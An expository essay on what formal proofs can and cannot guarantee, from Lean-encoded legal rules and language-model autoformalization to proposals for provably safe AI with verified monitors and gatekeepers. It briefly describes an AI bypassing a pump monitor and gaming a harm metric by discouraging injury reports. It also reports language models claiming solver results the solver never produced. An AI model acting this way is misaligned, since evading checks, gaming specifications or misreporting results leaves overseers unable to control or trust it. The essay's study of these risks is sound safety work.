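Guarantees in machine learning use much the same calculation. Suppose a spam filter classifies 299 random emails without a mistake. If its true error rate were above 1%, the chance of this would be less than 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. More emails are needed if someone chose the filter from 1,000 candidates because it made no mistakes. By the union bound, the chance that at least one candidate with a true error rate above 1% makes no mistakes on n emails is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, and getting this below 5% takes 986 emails. The kernel can check both calculations, but it can't check that next year's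 emails will resemble the sample, and spammers have a strong incentive to make them different.

In 2021 Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues published a Lean proof of a guarantee like this for decision stumps, classifiers that only compare one number with a threshold. Such a guarantee is much harder to prove for modern neural networks because they have far too many possible settings for simple counting to give a useful bound.

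Simulations often estimate a quantity by random sampling, which is called the Monte Carlo method. For example, one can estimate π by scattering points over a square and counting the share that land inside a quarter circle, which should be close to π/4. With 10,000 independent points, a standard inequality puts the chance that this share is off by 0.02 or more below 0.07%. Krippendorf and colleagues cite an Isabelle verification that Monte Carlo approximation converges under stated assumptions. Such guarantees limit how often estimates are far off, but they don't make any single estimate exact. Computers also usually generate their "random" points by a fixed rule, so independence is again an assumption about the machine.

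A method called ∂-CROWN applies to neural networks that approximate solutions of physical equations. It certifies a bound, without any probabilities, on how far a network's output can be from satisfying the equation anywhere in a continuous region, not just at sampled points. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that an output can nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the right solution. For the weight on the spring, 2A cos(ωt) satisfies x″ = −ω²x exactly, but if the weight started at A, this solution puts it twice as far out as it really is, at the start and at almost every moment afterwards.

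## Proofs in law and everyday argument

A proof about a legal case has to start from people's decisions on questions such as whether a person counts as a resident or whether an excuse is reasonable. People decide these questions by interpreting words. Measurement can't settle them, as it can when a physicist doubts whether a spring obeys an equation.

### A benefit rule in Lean

Suppose the rule for a benefit is "residents with income below 20,000 are eligible", and Maria applies with an income of 18,500. Lean can apply the rule to her:

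```
theorem maria_eligible (Person : Type) (maria : Person)
    (Resident Eligible : Person → Prop) (income : Person → ℕ)
    (rule : ∀ p, Resident p → income p < 20000 → Eligible p)
    (h₁ : Resident maria) (h₂ : income maria = 18500) :
    Eligible maria :=
  rule maria h₁ (by omega)
```

The last line is the proof. It applies the rule to Maria, using `h₁` for her residence and the `omega` tactic to show that 18,500 is less than 20,000. The kernel accepts it, so Maria is eligible if `rule`, `h₁` and `h₂` are all true.

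If Maria lives abroad for half the year, one official might decide that she is a resident because her family lives in the country, and another that she isn't because her job is elsewhere. The proof takes `h₁` as given, so it would be valid even if Maria had never been to the country.

A legislature can replace this judgement with a count, for example by defining a resident as someone who spends at least 183 days a year in the country. That is just over half of a 365-day year, so Maria's case may now depend on whether her travel days count. If a programmer adds such a definition without the legislature's authority, the doubt about premise P4, whether `h₁` is true of Maria, becomes a doubt about premise P2, whether the formal statement means what the law means.

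The rule makes residents with low incomes eligible, but its wording also leaves open whether anyone else is. With `rule` as written above, Lean can't prove that anyone is ineligible, even someone with a high income. A translator could write "if and only if" instead, but that would be a mistake if another section of the law makes all war veterans eligible.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Logic can't decide a case in the penumbra, because somebody first has to classify the object. Hart later called this feature of language open texture. His critic Lon Fuller thought even the core was uncertain,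 and asked whether the rule covers a working military truck that some citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial.

A formal definition can make a rule's scope precise. If a vehicle is anything with a motor that carries people, the rule allows bicycles and bans the truck, but it also bans electric wheelchairs. Lean can prove this, and a town council that learns of it early enough can change the wording. The proof doesn't establish what the rule ought to cover, though, and the council can't foresee every object that people will bring to the park.

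### Conclusions that a new fact can overturn

A shop opens on weekdays and today is Monday, so the shop is open. Then someone remembers that today is a public holiday, and the conclusion no longer holds. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible. In classical logic, which Lean's users normally rely on, adding a premise cannot overturn a conclusion. If A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ S, then A₁, …, Aₙ, B ⊢ S for any extra premise B, because the old proof doesn't use B and is still valid.

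Laws often state a general rule and list the exceptions elsewhere. Suppose another section makes full-time students ineligible for the benefit, and Maria is one. If "no full-time student is eligible" is added as a hypothesis, Lean can still prove that she is eligible, but it can now also prove that she isn't.

An, Bayless and colleagues describe Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that translates company policies into logic, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They tried it on a real airline's refund policy, which begins with a broad rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The service turned both the broad rule and the exceptions into strict rules, so a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The service flagged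 the contradiction and identified the two conflicting rules, which a person could then repair.

Formal systems handle exceptions in several ways:

- An explicit exception becomes part of the rule: a person is eligible if she is a resident, has a low income and is *not* a student. This works in classical logic, but someone must rewrite the rule for every new exception, and Maria has to prove that she isn't a student.
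- Negation as failure removes that burden. The program treats Maria as a non-student if every attempt to show that she is a student fails. This is safe only if the records are complete.
- A default rule has the form "if *a* holds, and *b* is consistent with the known facts, conclude *c*". Here *a* is that Maria is a resident with a low income, *b* is that she isn't a student, and *c* is that she is eligible.
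- Priorities settle which rule wins when two conflict.

Suppose the student rule outranks the general rule, and a further rule that restores eligibility to students with children outranks the student rule. The result then changes as the benefit office learns more:

| What the office knows | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria is a resident and earns 18,500 | General rule | Eligible |
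| She is also a full-time student | Student rule | Not eligible |
| She also has a child | Rule for students with children | Eligible |

A proof assistant can check this kind of reasoning if the theorem includes the known facts and the ranking of the rules. The theorem is then that these rules, applied to this file of facts, give the result "eligible". It remains true when the office learns of Maria's studies, but it is about the old file, so the office needs a new theorem for the updated one.

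### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates much of the 1981 Act into a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or has settled there. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion and prompts the user for any facts it needs, such as Peter's date of birth and his father's name. It can then display the rule and the facts behind each step.

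The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues left these as conditions in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, but they had chosen this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no court decisions yet complicated its meaning.

The hardest part was a section that treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A simple translation would use negation as failure and count the contrary as shown whenever the program can't find a qualifying parent. It would therefore deny citizenship to babies whose parents are both unknown, whom the section protects. Sergot and colleagues instead required the program to identify both parents and show that neither qualified.

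They also found a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up years later and neither qualified, the reason for the child's citizenship no longer holds, but the Act makes no provision for withdrawing it.

Sergot and colleagues worked by trial and error, because later sections kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. For example, parents can make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth, so the program had to record when a man legally became a child's father. They observed that people can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms.

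### From statutes to tax forms

In *Catala* (2021), Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko present a programming language built around rules and exceptions, a pattern they found throughout the American and other laws they studied. They based the language on default logic with priorities. Because a Catala program follows the same pattern as the statute, a lawyer can compare the two piece by piece. If two exceptions of equal rank apply at once, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes adding obligations, permissions and time to Catala. Language models would translate the statutes, and the system would include a small trusted kernel that is independent of those models.

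Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn US tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Their system writes one function for each box on a form, runs the program on sample returns and rewrites any function that gives a wrong value. With GPT-6, the finished program got all 51 test returns right, and accountants had written these returns independently. GPT-6 working directly from the forms, with web search, got 66% right. Most of the improvement came from writing a program at all, since GPT-6 scored 95% when it translated the forms in a single pass. (Neither 66% nor 95% is an exact share of 51 returns, so the comparison is approximate.)

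Lean serves here only as a programming language. Nobody proved that the program matches the law, and 51 correct returns are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Tests could miss an error in the function that computes the limit on deductions for state and local taxes, for example. The limit starts at $40,000 and falls by 30 cents for each dollar of *modified* adjusted gross income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. According to a comment in the code, the function approximates this with ordinary adjusted gross income, which leaves out certain income earned abroad that the modified figure adds back. For someone with $500,000 of ordinary adjusted gross income and $100,000 of such foreign income, the limit should be $10,000, but the function returns $40,000. Tests would reveal this only if one of the returns included such income.

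Han and colleagues chose forms because they need much less interpretation than statutes, though they also carry less legal authority. Vote counting also suits formalization, because the law describes something close to an algorithm. *Counting by the Book* (2026) reports a Lean verification of Alaska's ranked-choice elections. Claude helped write the proofs, but people wrote or reviewed all the major definitions, because deciding what to formalize and whether the definitions fit still required human judgement.

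Other projects try to automatically check translations of statutes into logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two formal versions. A mismatch means that at least one translation is wrong, but this check can miss mistakes. If the first translation turns "may" into "must", the English version will contain "must" and the second formal version will match the first.

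Some sentences have more than one correct translation. In "residents and students with income below 20,000 are eligible", the income limit might apply to both groups or only to students. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that certifies a translation if it matches at least one admissible reading, and abstains if the check is inconclusive. A resident who earns 30,000 is eligible under only one reading, so such a certificate doesn't establish whether she qualifies.

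### Checking a model's argument in ordinary language

People have also applied solvers to the reasoning that language models write. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does for ordinary language roughly what FaithSieve does for written mathematics. It translates each step into logic and uses a solver to check whether the earlier steps imply it, contradict it or leave it open. If they leave it open, a language model proposes premises that would support the step, and the step passes if it follows with these premises added.

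In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

| Step in the model's reasoning | Supporting premise | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023 | Age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
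| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The benefit rules |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

Feng and colleagues add that the system would report a contradiction if the second step were "at most 15". This is a mistake, because a person who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The step would lack support, but contradicting it requires the further premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Writing such premises down is useful because readers supply them without noticing.

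They tested the method on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column below follows from the model's overall accuracy on each dataset:

| Dataset | Answers that passed | Correct among those that passed | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (US tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

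Passing the proof check is strong evidence for the puzzles, where the text contains every rule. For medicine and tax law, it adds only 4 to 8 percentage points. Without the added premises, the share of tax answers that passed fell from 15.2% to 0.6%, so almost every tax argument that passed relied on something the model had left out. A second language model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax arguments acceptable. At that rate, if the premises were independent, an argument that needs five of them would have all five acceptable about 42% of the time.

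### Amazon's policy checks

Automated Reasoning checks take their premises from a company's policy document. Language models translate it into rules, and experts can correct the rules before anyone uses them. When a chatbot answers a customer, three models separately translate the answer, and a solver checks whether it follows from the rules. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations support it.

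AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Figures from An and colleagues show why this claim needs careful reading. In 1,689 test decisions, using rules that no human had corrected, the service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrong. They report 99.4% "soundness", the share of *all* decisions that weren't wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Among the approvals, 94.4% were right. The service approved only 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval.

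This may still be worthwhile for an airline, because a false promise of a refund costs more than passing a question to an employee. On the airline's refund policy, human correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none, though the test had only 62 questions.

Another of their examples shows what a solver can do and what it depends on. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 seems to fall just short, since (22.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. But she can also buy $15 of park credit for $9, which lowers her discount to 25%. Her admission then costs $38.125 before tax, of which the credit covers $15 and she pays $23.125 in cash. If the "final expense" is this cash plus the $9 she paid for the credit, her total with tax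 is 32.125 × 1.1 = $35.34, so she can enter. The solver found this option, which two Claude models had missed.

The result assumes "final expense" means the money she spends. If it means the price of admission, the tax is $3.81, the total is $35.94 and she can't enter. The solver's arithmetic is correct on either reading, and only the park can say which one it meant.

### Assumptions that contracts leave out

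Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often legal conclusions go beyond the text. They applied a strict logical standard to 400 examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements in which earlier annotators had marked whether a clause implies a conclusion. In 71 cases, a conclusion that the annotators had accepted didn't follow without an extra assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The conclusion that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

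Wang and colleagues also asked five language models to translate clauses into logic, run a solver and report the result. All five sometimes reported a result the solver did not give, presenting their own informal judgement as the solver's, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%. An overseer should therefore run the solver herself, for the same reason she runs a proof checker herself.

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026) accept in *VERGE* that some claims don't suit a solver. Their system sends logical and mathematical claims to a solver, and vague or common-sense claims to a panel of language models. When claims conflict, it looks for a minimal set to withdraw so that the rest are consistent. The final score can hide the difference between the two kinds of check. A claim that the solver proves scores 1.0, and one that the panel supports scores 0.9. The system accepts an answer at 0.75, so it can accept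 one even if the solver has proved none of its claims, as long as they don't contradict one another.

### Finding the premise in dispute

Suppose two officials disagree about whether Maria is eligible, but both accept the rule and her income. The Lean proof is valid, so the official who thinks she is ineligible must deny that she is a resident. They then only need to check where she lives. Wang and colleagues suggest automating this step for contracts. A solver would find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them.

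A solver can also construct an imaginary case in which all the premises hold, which shows that they are consistent. This rules out the kind of contradiction that An and colleagues found in the airline's rules, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. For example, "Everyone who owns a cat is a resident" is false but consistent with the benefit rule.

Small doubts about premises add up, even in a valid argument. If an argument has three premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the union bound guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 70% likely. With twenty premises at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Arguments about politics or medicine can easily need that many premises.

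A court can settle some premises of a legal argument by ruling on them, which no one can do in physics. If a court rules that Maria is a resident, she is one for the purposes of the benefit unless a higher court overturns the ruling.

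## Proposals to require a safety proof from AI systems

Several researchers have proposed that people should act on an AI's output only after a checker has accepted a proof that it meets a safety specification. Such a proof needs premises about machines, people and sometimes biology, so it depends heavily on P4 (that the assumptions in the formal statement are true of the world). No one can make an AI system safe by ruling that it is, as a court can with Maria's residency.

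### The proposal and its three parts

*Provably safe systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argued that even an AI nobody understands could be made to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They wanted to extend proof-carrying code to machinery. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would check a proof before acting. A terrorist group that used AI to make and spread a virus would then be blocked at every stage. Humans would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which seemed too messy to verify.

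Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure.

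The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weak or strong. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to equations derived from physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough to read. Nobody has to understand how the AI itself works internally.

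### An AI that runs a water pump

Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a water tank and tries to use electricity when it is cheap. The specification is that the level must stay between 100 and 200 cm. An engineer puts a small program, the monitor, between the AI and the pump. It reads the level once a minute and applies these rules:

```
reading of 103 cm or less:   pump on
reading of 196 cm or more:   pump off
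any other reading:           the AI decides
```

In the world model, the pump adds 3 cm per minute when it is on, customers draw between 0 and 2 cm per minute, and each reading is within 1 cm of the true level. If the level starts between the limits, it stays there whatever the AI decides. The proof is by induction, with the hypothesis that the level is between the limits when the monitor takes a reading.

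1. If the level is below 102, the reading is below 103 and the pump runs. It adds 3 cm per minute and customers take at most 2, so the level rises.
2. If the level is 102 or more, it can fall by at most 2 before the next reading, so it stays at or above 100.
3. If the level is above 197, the reading is above 196 and the pump is off, so the level can't rise.
4. If the level is 197 or less, it can rise by at most 3, so it stays at or below 200.

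The level is therefore still between the limits at the next reading, and the same argument applies again. A kernel could check all this easily. The engineer has to check the assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The level starts between 100 and 200 cm | Someone connects the monitor to an empty tank |
| The pump adds 3 cm per minute when on and nothing when off | The motor burns out |
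| Customers draw at most 2 cm per minute | Firefighters open the hydrants |
| Nothing else fills or drains the tank | The tank leaks |
| Readings are within 1 cm | The sensor sticks |
| The monitor runs every minute and alone controls the pump | The AI finds another way to switch the pump |

If firefighters draw 5 cm per minute, the level falls by 2 cm per minute even with the pump on. Starting from 150 cm, it reaches the lower limit in 25 minutes. The specification also doesn't rule out frequent switching, so an AI that turned the pump on and off every minute would satisfy it but might wear out the motor.

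Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps, so the guaranteed probability for a year is about 59% if ε is one in a million and 99.95% if ε is one in a billion. Someone still has to find evidence for the value of ε.

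### Proofs about actions and proofs about the network

The tank theorem holds for any AI because it is about the monitor. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that work on computers. It proposes proving that the software between an agent and the outside world enforces the safety rules for every output the agent could produce. Such a proof can cover deleting files, moving money and sending data over a network, because these actions must pass through that software. It doesn't cover what a person does after reading a message that the rules allow.

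Another approach is to check each action separately. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), an agent must state its actions in a fixed format instead of ordinary language. An action passes if a solver finds values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety rules together. This is weaker than a proof of safety when the state is only partly known. Suppose a rule forbids running the pump when the level is above 196 cm, and the sensor has failed. "Pump on" passes because the level might be 150 cm. It would be safer to accept an action only if it could not break a rule in any state consistent with what is known.

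*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) observes that network verification, which proves properties of the neural network itself, aims at the robustness of single networks. Such verification does not establish, for example, that an agent never approves a loan above the applicant's debt-to-income threshold. A short program that checks every approval could enforce that rule, if the income figures are right.

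### What people can prove about neural networks

Most of this work concerns local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust at a particular image if changing the image's colour values by up to a small amount ε each never changes the class it assigns. Testing can't establish this because there are too many variants to try. A picture in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

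Verifiers work with whole ranges of values. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 1 and 2, pass it unchanged through two neurons, and subtract the second neuron's value from the first, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range calculates that the output is between −1 and 1, because both neurons are between 1 and 2. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, while tracking how both neurons depend on x gives exactly 0. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for network verifiers, combines refined versions of both methods.

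Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the problems that the tools had to attempt. They include:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The controlled system is stable |
| Predictors of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Among others, predictions stay in an expected range |
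| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all of 150,528 input values change |

Transformers are the networks behind language models, but these two have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. DeepSeek's prover, with 7 billion parameters, is small for a language model but about 92,000 times as large as the larger of these two.

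Local robustness also doesn't show that the network's classification is correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign and every similar image for a speed limit sign is locally robust at that image. The verifiers can be wrong too, so the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round. In borderline cases, the result can depend on the software that runs the network.

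In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this would be impossible for larger networks.

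To find shorter proofs, they worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 50, 49 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so it answers 50. A proof based on this explanation has fewer cases to check, but it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out:

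| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Uses the division of the network into separate paths | About 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Also uses more of the explanation | About 2 million | At least 70.2% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to test explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a better bound for the same amount of work.

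The main obstacle is unexplained noise. If nobody knows how small errors in different parts of a network combine, the proof must assume that they combine as badly as possible. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to build such proofs in principle for deeper networks, using features that a separate tool has learned to recognise. In this method, each layer's error bound includes the previous layer's bound multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If each of 30 layers could double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about a million, and the bound would be useless.

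Nobody is close to proving that a large language model will behave well in general, so the safety proposals rely mostly on proofs about the model's outputs or the software around it.

### Proofs about symbols, risks in the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects, much as Fetzer did, that proofs can't guarantee physical outcomes. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified aspects of the lander's software, but nobody had a proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

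Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing one. The tank's table of assumptions, for example, can also serve as an inspection list. But the argument doesn't resolve Dickson's complaint about the word "guarantee", because writing down an assumption doesn't make it true.

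*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This worry seems minor. Dalrymple and colleagues propose also requiring the system to stay within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate, and a water tank would not leave those conditions.

### Models of people and biology

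Tegmark and Omohundro wanted design software to produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson replied that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

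A commenter on Dickson's article objected that he had attacked the hardest version of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Proving that requires a list of sequences rather than a simulation of the human body. This seems feasible, but such a machine might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. The biological objection therefore defeats the demand for designs that are provably safe for humans, but not the narrower proposal.

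To model human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The tank example assumes only that total demand stays between 0 and 2 cm per minute, without predicting when anyone will take a shower. This works because a pipe limits how fast customers can draw water from the tank. No similar limit applies to the reader of a chatbot's answer, who might post it online, put it in a speech or ignore it. If the proof has to cover everything a reader might do, hardly any answer can be proved safe.

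### A formal definition of harm

"Harm" is as open to interpretation as "resident", and a legislature can't fix its meaning for every situation an AI might encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and warn that a measurable substitute can stop reflecting harm once a capable AI optimises for it. If a hospital's specification counted only recorded injuries, an AI could satisfy it by discouraging staff from recording them.

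They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal target, and that better AI will help people write and criticise specifications. The first reply shows that the difficulty is widespread but doesn't solve it. A better answer is to avoid general terms such as "harm" where a narrower rule will do. For example, a rule can require that a tank not overflow or that a program not read a certain file without defining harm.

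### Starting conditions that nobody can measure

A perfect theory of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the current state of human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and Dickson thinks the point deserves much more attention. He cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

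The reply in the footnote is to infer the starting conditions from data and to be cautious about what remains uncertain. In practice, this means proving the theorem for every starting state that the measurements allow. The tank's proof needs only a range for the starting level, which a dipstick can check. But for a drug, the measurements allow so many starting states that requiring a cautious proof would probably rule out nearly everything.

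### Adversaries outside the model

An attacker could violate the world model's assumptions by bribing a technician or rewiring the pump to bypass the monitor. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, because it might contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous, intensive inspections.

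Tegmark and Omohundro propose building up from simple hardware that has its own proofs, including sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. This makes an attack harder, but the proof that a sensor detects tampering also assumes a list of ways to tamper. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the model's assumptions while the system runs and switching to a backup if an assumption fails. For example, the tank's operators could raise an alarm if the level fell while the pump was on.

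Dickson is also right that the user of a remote AI service can't know which system she is using, but for some tasks she doesn't need to. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short certificate to an action, showing that the action meets an agreed rule. The receiver can check the certificate without rerunning the agent's computation or seeing all its private data.

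### Safeguarded AI's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

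AI then advanced faster than the programme expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

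Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Its aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

This history partly supports Dickson, who accepted that AI would help with proving but expected modelling and specification to remain hard. ARIA has moved towards software, where an exact model is easiest to write. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will need to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions.

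### Where the proposal is practical now

The proposal works best when someone can describe the permitted actions exactly and make every action pass through one checkpoint. An organisation can already require this for an agent's access to files, networks and payments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda. It predicts that AI-written proofs will make such verification affordable for many more systems but won't eliminate all risks.

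Some evidence suggests that this kind of protection holds up under attack. In an earlier American military research programme, systems with formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, and one of these systems was a helicopter that could carry a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration at ARIA was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

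Industrial controllers are also good candidates if engineers know the machinery's limits and keep checking them. Small neural networks can be part of such a controller, and a large one can make the decisions if a verified monitor can overrule it, as in the tank example.

Requiring a proof for everything an AI produces would make it much less useful. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. A gatekeeper can stay safe by refusing whatever it can't certify, but it would then refuse some safe actions too. The paper suggests attaching a proof to each action, which saves the checker from searching for one but doesn't help when the formal system contains no such proof.

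In practice, the lack of adequate models and specifications would cause far more refusals. Medical advice, political writing and most conversation would fail the test. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but thinks using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer was a worldwide rule that powerful hardware must run only programs with a safety proof. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement, even on a gatekeeper, is less likely than it seemed in 2024.
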